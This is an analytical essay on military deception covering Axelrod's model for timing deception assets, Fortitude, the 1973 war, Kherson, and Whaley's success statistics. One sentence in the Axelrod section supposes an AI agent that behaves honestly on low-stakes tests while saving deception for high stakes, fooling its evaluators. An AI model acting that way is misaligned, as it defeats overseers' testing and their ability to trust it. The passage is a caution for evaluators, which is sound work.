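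Deception quickly gets harder as the number of channels the target relies on grows. Suppose a deceiver has an 80% chance of fooling each channel, independently of the others, and the target acts only if all the channels agree. The deception works 80% of the time with one channel, about 51% with three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and about 33% with five.

The lemma assumes that the channels are independent, and often they aren't. If a newspaper, an embassy and a radio station all repeat the same informant, the target has one channel but thinks he has three. The deceiver then needs to fool only the informant, and the apparent agreement makes the target more confident in the false report. A defender can use the lemma too, but only by adding channels that are independent.

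Deception planners need the enemy to see the false evidence they plant, but they usually also want to stop the enemy from gathering intelligence. An air force that destroys every enemy reconnaissance aircraft protects its secrets, but the enemy can then no longer photograph its dummy tanks. Planners therefore have to choose which of the enemy's intelligence channels to leave working.

Rein argues that aircraft, radar, satellites and computer networks have made deception much harder to coordinate, since a lapse in one place can undo the work everywhere else. If the Allies had bombed only Normandy before the landings, the bombing would have contradicted their story that they would land at Calais. But Rein does not think new sensors have made deception impossible, and *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) suggests that better observation may even increase the potential for it. For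 example, a government with excellent sensors might come to rely on them, and so lose more when an adversary fools them.

A deceiver needs his own channels for learning whether the story is working. The usual example is Ultra, the intelligence the British got by reading German coded messages. From it, the Allies learned that German troops were staying in Norway, and they concluded that their deception had succeeded. But Germany might have kept a garrison there anyway. Reports of the target's beliefs can also mislead. If Clarke had received only reports of what the Italians believed, he would have thought his plan was going perfectly. A planner should also check where the target's troops are going, and should know in advance which reports would be a reason to stop.

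### Making the target certain, or keeping him guessing

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), another study for the CIA, helped establish the distinction between ambiguity deception and misdirection, which makes the target confident of one particular falsehood. The U.S. Army recommends misdirection against strong-minded commanders who accept risk, and ambiguity against indecisive ones who avoid it. Misdirection takes more preparation, because the planner must know in detail what the target believes and how his intelligence system works.

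A small game shows what ambiguity is worth. An attacker can land at any of n sites, all equally good for him. The defender can defend only one. If the attacker chooses at random, the defender has one chance in n of being in the right place, so the landing succeeds with probability

(n − 1) / n

If the attacker chooses at random between two credible sites and the defender can guard only one, the attacker has a 1/2 chance of striking an unguarded site. A third credible site raises the chance to 2/3, and a fourth to 3/4. Even a clever defender cannot lower these odds, because a random choice cannot be predicted. Lefebvre's critics wanted this kind of result, one that the enemy could not spoil.

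Under the formula, each additional site raises the attacker's chance of success, but by less than the one before. The third site adds 1/6, while the tenth adds only 1/90. Every site also has to be credible. Suppose it takes ten dummy landing craft to make a beach look like the start of an invasion, and the attacker has twenty. He can create two convincing false sites, which makes three with the real one, and his chance is 2/3. If he instead puts five dummies on each of four beaches, the defender can dismiss all four, which leaves only the real site and reduces the attacker's chance to zero.

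Real coasts also limit n. A beach beyond the range of the attacker's fighters, or with no port nearby, is not a believable site, however many dummies the attacker puts opposite it. The defender may also be able to split his force, and if he can defend two of the three sites, the attacker's chance drops to 1/3.

Misdirection can beat any of these odds, since a defender who is certain of the wrong site leaves the right one open, but it can also do much worse. Suppose there are two sites. If a defender who sees through the trick goes straight to the real one, misdirection is better than offering three credible sites only if it works more than two times in three. If a failed trick leaves him guessing between the two sites, it has to work only more than one time in three. The choice therefore depends heavily on what the defender would learn from a failed deception, which planners probably find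 harder to estimate than how many dummies they have.

### When to spend a deception asset

Some means of deception are hard to use twice. A double agent can send true reports for years, but after one disastrous false report the enemy may never trust him again. A routine that has lulled the enemy is also hard to reuse, because the enemy will watch it closely once it has hidden an attack. Planners therefore have to decide whether to use such an asset now or save it for something more important.

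Axelrod, a political scientist, worked out a rule for this. His owner faces a series of events. He knows the stakes of the present one but knows only how often large and small stakes turn up in general, and he cannot influence them. Axelrod showed that the best policy under these assumptions is to set a threshold and use the asset whenever the stakes reach it. The value of the asset, V, then depends on six quantities:

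- p is the probability that an event's stakes reach the threshold.
- a is the average stakes of the events that reach it.
- b is the average stakes of the events that fall below it.
- E is the gain from using the asset, as a multiple of the stakes.
- Q is the probability that the asset survives being used.
- D is the discount per event, or how much less the next event counts than this one.

With probability p the owner uses the asset. He gains Ea on average, and with probability Q he still has the asset for the next event, where it is worth (1 − D)V to him today. With probability 1 − p he holds back. He then loses b, because he let the event go against him, but he keeps the asset. Together these give

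V = p[Ea + (1 − D)QV] + (1 − p)[−b + (1 − D)V]

Collecting the terms in V gives

V = [Epa − (1 − p)b] / [D + (1 − D)(1 − Q)p]

The top line is the average result of one event. The bottom line is larger when the asset is used up faster or when the future counts for less.

Suppose that nine events in ten have stakes of 1 and the tenth has stakes of 100. Let E = 1, Q = 0.5 and D = 0.05. An owner who uses the asset every time has p = 1 and average stakes of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. His asset is worth 10.9 / 0.525, or about 20.8. An owner who waits for the large stakes has p = 0.1, a = 100 and b = 1. His asset is worth (10 − 0.9) / 0.0975, or about 93.3. Waiting makes the asset worth more than four times as much, even though he loses nine events out of ten.

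Waiting is not always right. If the asset always survived its use (Q = 1), using it every time would be worth 218 and waiting only 182. Waiting also loses its advantage in this example when D exceeds about 0.69, which could happen if the asset is likely to disappear before the next event. Thresholds can also be too high, as Axelrod illustrates with dice. His figures fit a game in which you either collect double your roll and stop, or pay the amount rolled and roll again. On average, stopping at any roll earns $7, waiting for at least a three earns $8.25, and waiting for a six loses $3.

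The losses during the wait can be terrible. According to a well-known story, the British let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry in 1940 to avoid revealing that they could read German codes. Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute this account, but a government that followed his rule strictly might face that choice.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapts the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. It distinguishes a method's stealth, the chance that it will still work after being used, from its persistence, the chance that it will still work later if left unused. High persistence favours waiting, because there will probably be another opportunity, while high stealth favours using the method sooner, because using it is unlikely to ruin it. Where the stakes are always about the same, as for a criminal with stolen credit card numbers, the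 owner should start at once and continue for as long as possible.

They found that the model fitted Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and a hasty Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. Neither case is a strong test of the model, because they judged the stakes after the attacks, and an attack is itself a reason to think the stakes were high.

The rule's most useful implication is for the deceiver's target, who should expect a deceiver following it to behave honestly whenever the stakes are below his threshold. Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a one in ten chance that an informant is working for the enemy, and he then sends 20 accurate reports about small matters. An honest informant would do that, but so would a double agent whose controllers were saving him for something important, so the service should still think the chance is one in ten.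 In practice, its officers will probably trust him more with every report. Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. Someone who tests an AI agent only on tasks where it has little to gain by deceiving could make the same mistake.

Axelrod suggested that the parties to a treaty divide a withdrawal or disarmament, where possible, into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that no stage stands out as the one worth cheating on. But he and Iliev later concluded that an attacker who faces constant stakes has no reason to wait. Equal stages might therefore lead a party to cheat earlier rather than prevent cheating, though the other side would find out before it had given up much.

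## How were decisions steered in the best-documented military cases?

On 6 June 1944 the Allies landed about eight divisions in Normandy. They had spent months using a deception plan, Operation Fortitude, to try to stop the German army from concentrating against them. Historians know more about Fortitude than about almost any other deception, because the written plan survives and the Allies could read German files and question German commanders after the war. Historians still disagree about how much it achieved.

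The plan was meant to keep German reserves away from the landing area for the first fourteen days after the landing. Allied headquarters estimated that General Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the landing forces, would need until 20 June to establish a secure beachhead, according to Farquhar's chapter on Fortitude in Rein's collection.

### Normandy: keeping an army at Calais

The Germans already expected the main landing at the Pas de Calais. The Channel is narrowest there, fighters from England could cover the beaches, and the road to the German heartland is short. Germany's 1940 plan to invade England had used the same strait, and Farquhar thinks the Germans assumed the Allies would reverse that plan. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel had about 18 divisions north of the Seine, in the Calais region, and five in Normandy.

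To reinforce this expectation, the Allies announced that George Patton, whom the Germans particularly respected, commanded the First United States Army Group in south-east England. The group had grown out of a real headquarters that German intelligence already knew about, but many of its divisions did not exist. In the Allies' story, a landing in Normandy would draw German reserves there before Patton landed at Calais, so the real landing would fit the story rather than disprove it.

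German aircraft rarely got through to photograph England, so German intelligence relied mainly on spies and intercepted radio. The British controlled all the spies. The most trusted was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, who passed on reports from 27 sub-agents that he and the British had invented. Another was a Polish officer, Roman Garby-Czerniawski, codenamed Brutus, who claimed to work at Patton's headquarters. Radio operators imitated the invented divisions while Montgomery's real units kept to telephone lines and messengers. Allied bombers flew about four missions against the Calais region for every one against Normandy. A German analyst could see that the spies, the radio and the bombing agreed, but the Allies controlled all three, so he had almost none of the independent channels that Jones's lemma says make deception harder.

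Ultra also gave the British unusually good feedback on which reports the Germans believed. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) calls this arrangement a closed loop. The questionnaires that German intelligence sent its agents also showed the British what the Germans did not know.

By May 1944 the Germans thought there were 79 divisions in Britain, when there were 52. They may have caused some of this error themselves. Tidewater writes in *Operation FORTITUDE (D-Day Deception)*, a post on a sports forum, that German intelligence officers doubled their figures because they expected a rival office to halve them before Hitler saw them. If so, the officers had their own reason to accept the fictional divisions the Allies were inventing.

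Fortitude's results were mixed before the landing, and it did not persuade Rommel that Normandy was safe. Bickell (2000), a sceptical article in the journal *War & Society*, examined what German units did. As Tidewater summarises it, Rommel strengthened Normandy in May by moving one armoured division to Caen, just behind the future British beaches, another to Le Mans, and an airlanding division to the Cotentin peninsula.

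The deception worked better after the landing. On 8 June Hitler released the 1st SS Panzer Division, an armoured division near Calais, to fight in Normandy. Just before midnight Garbo radioed that the landing was a diversion and that the next attack would probably come at the Pas de Calais. According to Tavares, the message had reached Hitler by the evening of 9 June. By 7:30 the next morning, Hitler had cancelled the division's move. He released it again on 17 June, and it reached Normandy on 25 June.

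That journey took eight days. At the same speed, a division that set out on 8 June would have arrived around 16 June, within Montgomery's fourteen days. The cancellation therefore kept one powerful division away for about nine days, when it could have done the most harm.

It is less clear who deserves the credit. Tidewater credits Brutus, who reported Patton as saying that it was time to begin operations around Calais. A German agent in Stockholm, whom the British did not control, had also concluded that Normandy was a diversion. Any or all of these reports may have persuaded Hitler, or his existing beliefs may have.

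Other things also kept German troops away from Normandy. Allied aircraft had destroyed bridges over the Seine, and Hitler kept much of the armour under his own control. Caution would also explain much of it. A commander who thought a second landing was unlikely, say a one in five chance, might still keep a reserve at Calais, because a landing there with no reserve to meet it would have been a disaster.

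Tavares suggests that Germany may have lost the war because of Fortitude, and counts seven divisions that the deception held at Calais. The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues that other factors contributed at least as much to the victory and that the Allies could have won without the deception. Her book led HistoryNet, a history magazine's website, to question the usual story about Garbo. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes Roger Hesketh, one of the deception's planners, expressing surprise that the Germans had been misled "on such slender evidence".

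Bickell's position seems the most reasonable. He accepts that the Germans believed until the end of June that Normandy was a large but secondary landing, and that by August they no longer expected a second one. Fortitude probably didn't create the German belief that the main landing would come at Calais, but it helped that belief last for several weeks after the Normandy landing should have weakened it.

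### Norway: the troops who stayed anyway

A second branch of the plan, Fortitude North, threatened an invasion of Norway from Scotland. Radio operators simulated a British Fourth Army that didn't exist, and British newspapers printed its football results and wedding announcements. Farquhar writes that the operation used fewer than 500 men, while about 400,000 German soldiers, sailors and airmen remained in Norway until the end of the war. That would be a large effect for such a small operation if the deception had been what kept them there.

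The Allies' fake radio traffic almost certainly had no effect. According to Tavares, the German units in Norway that listened to enemy radio had moved to Finland to listen to the Soviets instead. Hesketh later found no evidence that either the radio traffic or the visual displays had contributed anything.

The double agents Garbo and Brutus both reported on the Fourth Army, and the Germans replied with anxious questions about landings in Denmark and southern Sweden. But Alfred Jodl, Hitler's operations chief, told interrogators that Hitler had feared an attack on Scandinavia throughout the war. Jodl said there were 250,000 troops in Norway, fewer than Farquhar's figure, and that 150,000 of them were insurance against an Allied landing. The garrison was there before Fortitude North began and stayed for months after the Allies ended the deception.

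Fortitude North may still have been worth doing, since it took so few resources that even a small chance of holding one division in Norway would have justified it. But that does not prove it kept any divisions there.

### Alam el Halfa: a map in a wrecked car

In late August 1942 Rommel was preparing to attack the British line at El Alamein, in Egypt. He planned to break through in the south, swing round behind the British and turn north towards the coast. The ridge of Alam el Halfa lay across his route, and the British expected him there.

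Armies in the desert used "going maps", which showed where the ground would bear vehicles. Francis de Guingand, Montgomery's chief of staff, described after the war how the British drew a false one and left it in a wrecked scout car for the Germans to find. It showed firm ground south of the ridge, where there was soft sand. Rommel wanted to believe the map because he was short of fuel, and a short route over hard ground would save some.

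Rommel attacked on the night of 30 August. His tanks turned north earlier than he had planned, struggled through soft sand, failed to take the ridge, and began to withdraw on 2 September. The British had only this one channel for the map and apparently no feedback, so they could not tell from the tanks' movements why they had gone that way.

The British evidence that the map had influenced Rommel's choice of route came in November, when they captured General Wilhelm von Thoma, who reportedly told them so. But Thoma had only come to Africa in September, after the battle, so he could at best repeat what other officers had told him. He was also a prisoner speaking to captors who would have welcomed that answer. De Guingand, who passed the story on, had helped to arrange the deception.

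Rommel explained the early turn differently. He wrote in his papers that the minefields had delayed him, he had lost surprise, and the British armour was now ready, so a wide sweep would have exposed his flank. His fuel shortage was another reason to avoid one. These reasons are enough to explain the turn without the map, though the map may have made the decision easier. The British certainly planned a deception at Alam el Halfa, but it is doubtful that the deception steered anyone. A German staff paper written before the attack that relied on the map would be much better evidence than Thoma's recollection.

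### Egypt and Israel, 1973: an exercise that became a war

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israel had a small regular army and depended on reservists, so it counted on 24 to 48 hours' warning to call them up. Israeli intelligence did not conclude that war was coming until early that morning, and the attack began at about two in the afternoon, so most reserve units could not mobilise in time.

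The Israeli preconception was unusually explicit. Tovy, in another chapter of Rein's collection, describes what Israelis called "the Concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike targets deep inside Israel, especially air bases, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israeli intelligence did not expect Egypt to have the necessary weapons before 1975 or 1976.

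The Concept was sensible if Egypt wanted to reconquer the whole of Sinai. But in October 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, decided on a smaller war, to which the Concept did not apply. His army would cross the Suez Canal, take a strip 8 to 12 kilometres wide, and stay under the protection of its own anti-aircraft missiles.

Sadat had the Concept studied before he exploited it. Israel published no official statement of its security policy, so his analysts worked from interviews with Israeli leaders, who had a lot to say because an election was due in October 1973. The Egyptians then supplied evidence to match:

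- They let Arab and foreign newspapers report that Egypt's army had decayed since Sadat expelled his Soviet military advisers in 1972.
- They spread rumours of a quarrel with Syria.
- Sadat's speeches turned from war to diplomacy and the economy.

The reports about the army were true for some months after the advisers left, but they were misleading by the autumn because the army had recovered. Tovy's account leaves open whether Sadat expelled the advisers to deceive Israel, but the Egyptians saw what Israel concluded from the expulsion and kept exploiting that conclusion. Tovy is also unsure whether Egyptian officials' talks with the Americans were part of the deception or a way for Sadat to keep a real alternative open.

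The preparations along the canal were much more clearly planned. Egypt had held large exercises every spring and autumn since 1968, and it presented the October build-up as another one. It called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and released many of them on 4 October. Convoys took bridging equipment to the canal, hid some of it there and drove away. Soldiers fished and swam in view of Israeli lookouts. Division commanders learned the date of the attack only on 3 October, and brigade and battalion commanders only on 5 October, which left few people who could give the secret away.

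Israel had also been through a false alarm that spring. Reports of an attack in May led it to raise its alert, form a new armoured division and begin mobilising reserves. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, said that war was very unlikely. No war came, and his standing rose. It is still unclear whether Egypt meant to attack in May. If the Israeli alert made Egypt postpone, Zeira's mistaken forecast looked correct, and the officers who had called for the alert seemed to have done so needlessly.

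Mobilising is expensive for a country whose soldiers are also its workers, and an opponent who can cause alarms cheaply can impose that expense repeatedly. But even at the 4% probability of war that Egypt's earlier mobilisations seemed to suggest, calling up the reserves would have been worthwhile if being caught unprepared was more than 25 times as harmful as a needless call-up. Israel may have both misjudged the probability and been too reluctant to act on a small one.

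The Egyptians could get feedback from the Israeli press, which reported Egyptian statements and quoted Israeli officials who concluded that war was not coming. This was poorer evidence than decrypted messages, since politicians have reasons to sound confident before an election. Press reports were still useful because the Egyptians wanted Israel to do nothing, and a large mobilisation would have been hard to miss.

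The main rival explanation is that Israel deceived itself. The Concept was older than the Egyptian plan, and Tovy writes that Israeli intelligence knew about all the Egyptian activity but misread it. It might have explained away the build-up even without the fishing and the planted stories. Tovy also relies partly on memoirs by Egyptian commanders, who had reason to present the surprise as their own achievement. Even so, the exercise probably mattered. Egypt had to place tens of thousands of troops and their bridges near the canal, and without an exercise Israel would have needed another innocent explanation for them. In response to the failure, Israel's intelligence service later appointed officers to argue against the prevailing view.

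### Kherson and Kharkiv, 2022: a plan or an opening?

Through the summer of 2022 Ukrainian officials talked openly about retaking Kherson, a city in the south that Russia had captured early in its invasion. Russia moved troops south. Ukraine began its Kherson offensive on 29 August, and in early September it also attacked in the Kharkiv region, far to the north-east, where the Russian line was thin. Within days Ukraine had recaptured Izium and Kupiansk, two towns the Russians depended on for supplies.

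Russian commanders had good reasons to worry about Kherson, because their troops there had the Dnipro river behind them and only a few vulnerable crossings. Ukraine therefore didn't have to invent a threat. It could follow the results by watching where Russian units went, which is what Dudley Clarke would have wanted to know.

In *Assessing Deception Projection via OSINT*, Mitchell (2024) treats the Kherson story as a planned deception and tries to measure its effect. Mitchell collected English and Russian mentions of a Kherson counter-offensive from news and social media between April and August 2022, and found that their number and Russian troop movements rose together. Mitchell attributes this to the "illusory truth effect", the tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it repeatedly, which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino demonstrated in experiments in 1977.

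The comparison does not show what caused what. Headlines about Kherson might have led Russia to send troops there, but troop movements toward the city would also produce headlines, and fighting in the south could have caused both. Mitchell accepts that data of this kind cannot establish cause and effect, and that doing so would take classified sources. It is also odd to invoke the illusory truth effect here, because the story was true and a Russian general did not need to hear it repeatedly to find it plausible. Ukraine did attack at Kherson, and the Russians left the city in November.

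It is harder to tell whether Ukraine planned a deception at all. On one account, it publicised its Kherson offensive to draw Russian troops away from Kharkiv. On another, it simply wanted Kherson back, Russia reinforced the city because it saw the attack coming, and Ukrainian commanders then noticed how few troops were left in the north-east. A middle possibility is that Ukraine planned both attacks, talked about the one it could not hide and kept quiet about the other. All three would produce the same headlines, Russian troop movements and attack at Kharkiv.

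A Ukrainian order from before the Russian transfers, naming Kharkiv as the real objective and Kherson as the distraction, would largely settle whether the threat to Kherson was a planned deception. Officials' statements after the victory can't settle it, because a government has good reason to claim it planned an opportunity that it merely used well. Until such an order appears, Kherson and Kharkiv are good evidence that a public threat can coincide with a useful enemy movement, but weak evidence that a deception caused the movement.

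Russia's commanders may have understood the threat to Kherson and still lost at Kharkiv. If they had too few troops to hold both places, strengthening one would weaken the other whatever they believed.

### Why success is hard to prove

In each case the deceiver worked with something the target already believed or wanted, an approach known as Magruder's principle. This makes a deception easier to carry out, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the deception affected the target's decision. If the story matches what the target already thinks, he would probably have done much the same without it. Changing a commander's mind completely would leave clearer evidence, but planners rarely attempt it.

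The deceivers also wanted different actions from their targets. The Allies wanted German divisions to stay where they were, and Egypt wanted Israel not to mobilise. But a target may do nothing for other reasons, such as doubt, habit or slow paperwork. The false map at Alam el Halfa was meant to make Rommel choose a particular route, and the Kherson story, if it was a deception, was meant to make Russia move troops. Movements like these are easier to observe than inaction, but the evidence about the target's reasons is poor for both Alam el Halfa and Kherson.

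Regens and Vandepeer (2023) warn in *Piercing the Veil of Darkness?*, as the US Army's planners do, that a deceiver can give an adversary a false picture and change their mind without getting the desired response. In Norway, the troops stayed although nobody was listening to the radio traffic, so getting the desired response doesn't prove that the deception created a false picture or changed anyone's mind. Normandy is the only one of these cases with good evidence for every step, because the record includes Garbo's message, its route to Hitler and the cancelled order. But it supports a delay of about nine days for one division much better than it supports the claim that a spy saved the invasion.

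## How often does military deception succeed?

Barton Whaley, who worked out the six methods of hiding and showing with J. Bowyer Bell, also tried to count how often deception works. *Stratagem* (Whaley 1969) lists 168 military operations from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 and records whether the attacker used deception and whether he achieved surprise. By 1979 Whaley had a list of 232 battles, running up to 1973. *Deception Maxims*, the 1980 CIA study, used this list to test some of the rules American planners follow. Its main counts cover 224 of the battles.

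| Kind of battle | Battles | Attacker achieved surprise | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With deception | 138 | 129 | 93% |
| Without deception | 86 | 27 | 31% |
| Deception built on the enemy's preconceptions | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Deception not built on them | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| After false alarms | 26 | 24 | 92% |
| Without false alarms | 198 | 132 | 67% |

At face value, attackers almost always achieved surprise when they used deception and usually failed to when they did not. The figures also seem to support Magruder's principle, but that comparison is weak. Each of its two groups contains only four failures, and two more successes in the group of 21 would have raised its success rate from 81% to 90%. Knowing that a deception worked also makes it easier to identify the preconception it exploited.

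The false alarms also had different causes. In the 1969 data, attackers achieved surprise in 17 of the 20 operations that followed false alarms. In at least five of those 17, some of the warnings were correct when the defender received them, but the attacker then postponed. So the alarms often resulted from delays rather than a deliberate attempt to condition the defender to ignore warnings. Three of the five cases are Germany's attacks on the Netherlands, Belgium and France on 10 May 1940, so a single offensive counts three times.

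Whaley's data give somewhat better support to threatening several places at once. The enemy misjudged the place of attack in 26 of 49 operations where the attacker threatened only one place, 22 of 30 with two places, 22 of 26 with three or four, and all seven with five or more. The gains shrink as the number of places grows, much as they do in the formula for landing sites.

### How Whaley chose the battles

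Whaley collected every case he could find of strategic surprise or deception, 68 in all, and added 47 examples of tactical surprise or deception. For contrast, he chose 53 battles because they had involved neither. He said that the sample was not random.

The success rate without deception depends largely on how many contrast battles Whaley looked up. The 1969 list has 30 battles with surprise and no deception, so with 53 contrast battles the rate is 30 out of 83, or 36%. With only ten, it would have been 30 out of 40, or 75%, and with 200 it would have been 13%. The 31% in the CIA study has the same problem if the larger list was built the same way.

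Whaley was also more likely to notice deceptions that worked. About halfway through his research, he made it a rule to search closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, following up even faint hints. This helps uncover forgotten ruses, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often ruses succeed, because a failed ruse causes no surprise and so wouldn't prompt a search.

Whaley lists lopsided casualties as another clue to surprise or deception, which makes one of his most striking results partly circular. With surprise, the enemy suffered an average of 14.5 casualties for each of the attacker's, compared with 1.7 without it. A few mass surrenders account for much of the difference, and when he removed the most extreme tenth of the cases, the figures fell to 5.3 and 1.1.

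*Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's own journal, summarised a talk that Whaley gave in April 1972 and printed the larger casualty ratios, 15 and 1.7, without the trimmed ones. It also quoted him as saying that deception makes the chances of surprise eight times better. *Stratagem* counts 74 surprises in 84 operations with deception and 30 in 83 without, so surprise was about two and a half times as likely with deception. The eightfold difference in the book is between the casualty ratios.

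### The missing failures

A list made up almost entirely of battles leaves out most deceptions that were not followed by one. In 1943, British planners ran a group of deceptions called COCKADE, meant to make Germany expect a Channel crossing that year and keep troops in Western Europe. The Allies did not cross the Channel until 1944, so COCKADE had no battle of its own to include in the database.

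The CIA study treats COCKADE as a failure. Whaley counts it as a success and credits it with holding about 30 of the nearly 50 German divisions in France and the Low Countries. He does not explain how he arrived at 30, and Germany needed troops in occupied France whether or not it expected an invasion. The CIA's verdict seems safer, but the disagreement shows how much a success rate can depend on who scores the cases.

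If historians have missed 60 failed deceptions, the total would rise from 138 to 198, and the success rate would fall from 93% to about 65% (129 of 198). The rate would fall to 31% only if they had missed about 273 failures. That is a lot to miss, so deception probably does make surprise more likely. But the 31% is itself unreliable, and nobody knows how many failures are missing.

### Other reasons for the pattern

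Attackers who use deception may differ from other attackers in ways that also help them achieve surprise. Whaley concedes that his figures cannot prove cause, and that generals who think of deception may be the kind who win anyway. They may also have had more time to prepare or better intelligence about the enemy.

In Whaley's 1969 data, attackers achieved surprise more often with deception even when only land operations are counted. They achieved it in 46 of 50 land operations with deception (92%) and 26 of 75 without (35%). Looking at land operations separately matters because landings from the sea could widen the overall gap. Attackers used deception in 85% of landings but only 40% of land operations, and landings may be harder to predict even without deception, because ships can approach many different beaches.

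Some patterns in the data are probably due to chance. Attackers achieved surprise in 12 of the 14 operations begun on a Friday, but in only 12 of the 25 begun on a Sunday. Whaley could not explain this difference. If you sort a list of battles in enough ways, you will find a few differences like it.

### Surprise is not the same as the wanted decision

Whaley counts an enemy as surprised if the enemy failed to predict the attack itself or its place, time, strength or style. An enemy who knows where the attack will fall but expects it a day later can therefore count as surprised. Deception planners have the more specific goal of getting the enemy to take, or not take, a particular action.

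Dudley Clarke's Somaliland plan shows the difference between surprising an enemy and getting him to do what you want. The plan sent Italian troops to the place the British meant to attack, yet it could have counted as a success in Whaley's data if the Italians had misjudged when the British would attack Eritrea. Most of Fortitude's effect came after the Normandy landing, when the landing was no longer a surprise, so a database of surprises would leave most of that effect out.

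Deception seems to help attackers in battle by producing surprise. After Whaley removed the extreme cases, defenders suffered 6.3 casualties for every one the attackers suffered when deception and surprise occurred together, and 2.0 when there was surprise without deception. When deception failed to produce surprise, the figure was only 1.3, close to the 1.1 for battles with neither. But the 1.3 figure is based on only five cases, and casualties are an imperfect measure of whether an operation achieved its purpose.

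Whaley compared the results of landings from the sea with what the commanders had intended. Attackers who used deception met or exceeded their aims in 17 of 28 landings, while those who did not use it did so in one of five. Both groups were defeated outright at about the same rate, in six of the 28 landings and one of the five. Five landings are too few for a firm comparison, but the six defeats show that an attacker can fool the defender and still lose.

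### A random sample and some later wars

Armies appear to use deception less often than earlier writers thought. Those writers estimated that more than 80% of operations involved it, but Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, took a random sample of 40 historical battles and found it in 30 to 53% (12 to 21 battles). Chance could easily shift a figure from so small a sample by 15 percentage points, but that would not raise even the 53% to 80%.

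Some of the difference may come from misreading Whaley's 82% as the share of military operations that involved deception, when it is the share of strategic surprises that did. Even so, 62% of the battles in the CIA's counts involved deception, which is more than Skeffington's highest figure, so Whaley's list probably contains more deception than an ordinary set of battles would.

Random sampling keeps a researcher from favoring famous ruses, but it can't account for deceptions that the histories don't record, so the true frequency could be higher than Skeffington's range. Skeffington's percentages also can't replace the 93%, because they measure how often armies try deception rather than how often it works.

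In a Missouri State University thesis, *Deception in Modern Warfare and Strategic Affairs*, Kennedy (2010) studied 80 battles in 21 wars from 1969 to 2009 and ten further cases of strategic deception. Kennedy found that the use of deception may have declined, and found more reliance on superior firepower than studies of earlier periods had.

This might mean that deception had stopped working, or that stronger armies no longer felt they needed it. Kennedy also writes that adversaries of the United States rely on deception to offset American strength, which fits the second explanation better. But a count of battles isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and an apparent decline could also arise because researchers used different criteria to select battles to study.

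New technology is another reason not to apply Whaley's rate to present wars. Toroi (2024), in *Dissecting Deception Operations*, argues that sensors and abundant information have made it harder to conceal forces and to deceive successfully, so armies must concentrate on hiding their intentions. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that deception can still succeed on such a visible battlefield, citing the American-led campaign against Iraq in 1991 and Ukraine's 2024 attack on the Russian region of Kursk. These two successes show that deception is still possible, but not how often it works.

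### True plans dismissed, false plans believed

In ten of Whaley's cases, the victim obtained detailed documents about the attacker's plans. Five sets were false and had been planted, and according to Whaley the victims believed all five. The other five were genuine plans that the attacker had lost, and the victims dismissed four.

The best-known case of planted documents is Operation Mincemeat in 1943. The British dressed a corpse as a Royal Marines officer and attached a briefcase of papers suggesting that the Allies would land in Greece. Regens and Vandepeer recount that the German high command failed to identify Sicily as the real target. Whaley points out that the trick was an old one. The British had used a haversack of false papers against the Turks at Gaza in 1917, and according to a Roman writer, Philip of Macedon did something similar in about 340 BC. This type of trick can evidently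 be reused, unlike a double agent who has been exposed.

If the victims had been just as likely to believe a false document as a genuine one, all four documents they dismissed would have been genuine only about one time in 42. But the ten cases are not all sound or independent. Belgium and France in May 1940 are two of the four dismissed leaks, and both probably involve the papers from the lost German aircraft that landed in Belgium. One of the five successful plants, the false map at Alam el Halfa, may not have influenced Rommel at all. Counting Belgium and France as one case and leaving out Alam el Halfa leaves eight cases, and the same pattern would appear among them by chance about one time in 14.

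The pattern also has a fairly ordinary explanation. A deceiver writes a false plan to fit what the enemy already expects, while a real plan may contradict those expectations, especially if the attacker is trying to surprise the enemy. The sample suggests that intelligence officers can go wrong by judging a document mainly by whether it fits their expectations, but it does not show that they generally prefer false documents to real ones.

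### When deception rebounds on the deceiver

Whaley thinks deception takes few resources. He estimates that the deceptions for the Normandy landing occupied perhaps 2,000 men, many of them part-time and none of them regular front-line troops. His main exception is diversionary attacks, in which soldiers die. A deception can also mislead the deceiver's own side or give the enemy useful information.

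In 1916 British intelligence spread a false story that Britain was about to land troops on the Belgian coast. The Germans believed it and moved troops there. Other British officers, who did not know about the ruse, saw these movements and concluded that Germany was preparing to invade England. The deception's success thus caused an invasion scare.

Secrecy makes such accidents hard to prevent. Whaley advises planners to tell very few people about a deception, but anyone they don't tell may mistake its effects for an enemy plan. Telling more people would reduce this danger but make a leak more likely.

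In 1944 the Germans built decoy sites for the V-2, their new long-range rocket, and the decoys helped the British estimate how many rockets Germany had. For example, suppose an analyst knows that an army builds two decoys for every real site. If he identifies 30 decoys, he can infer that there are about 15 real sites, even if he has not found any of them. Whaley complained that analysts usually discarded dummies once they had recognised them, even though their pattern might have revealed the enemy's plan.

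## Does the approach work on governments and publics outside battle?

Deception in battle usually targets one commander. Wars also depend on the governments that decide whether to send weapons and the publics that elect them. Since about 2000, Chinese and NATO writers have extended their theories of influence to both.

In 2003 China revised the rules for political work in the People's Liberation Army, its armed forces. The new rules told the army's political department to organise public opinion warfare, psychological warfare and legal warfare, as Mattis (2018), in *China’s ‘Three Warfares’ in Perspective*, explains. Chinese officers call them the "three warfares". China Brief's *The PLA’s Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares* summarises how a 2015 textbook from China's National Defense University defines them:

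- Public opinion warfare uses the media to weaken the adversary's will to fight and to keep China's own soldiers and civilians united.
- Psychological warfare undermines the adversary's resolve and decision-making, and worsens internal disputes so that the enemy splits into factions.
- Legal warfare uses domestic law, international law and the laws of war to make China's position look lawful and the adversary's illegitimate.

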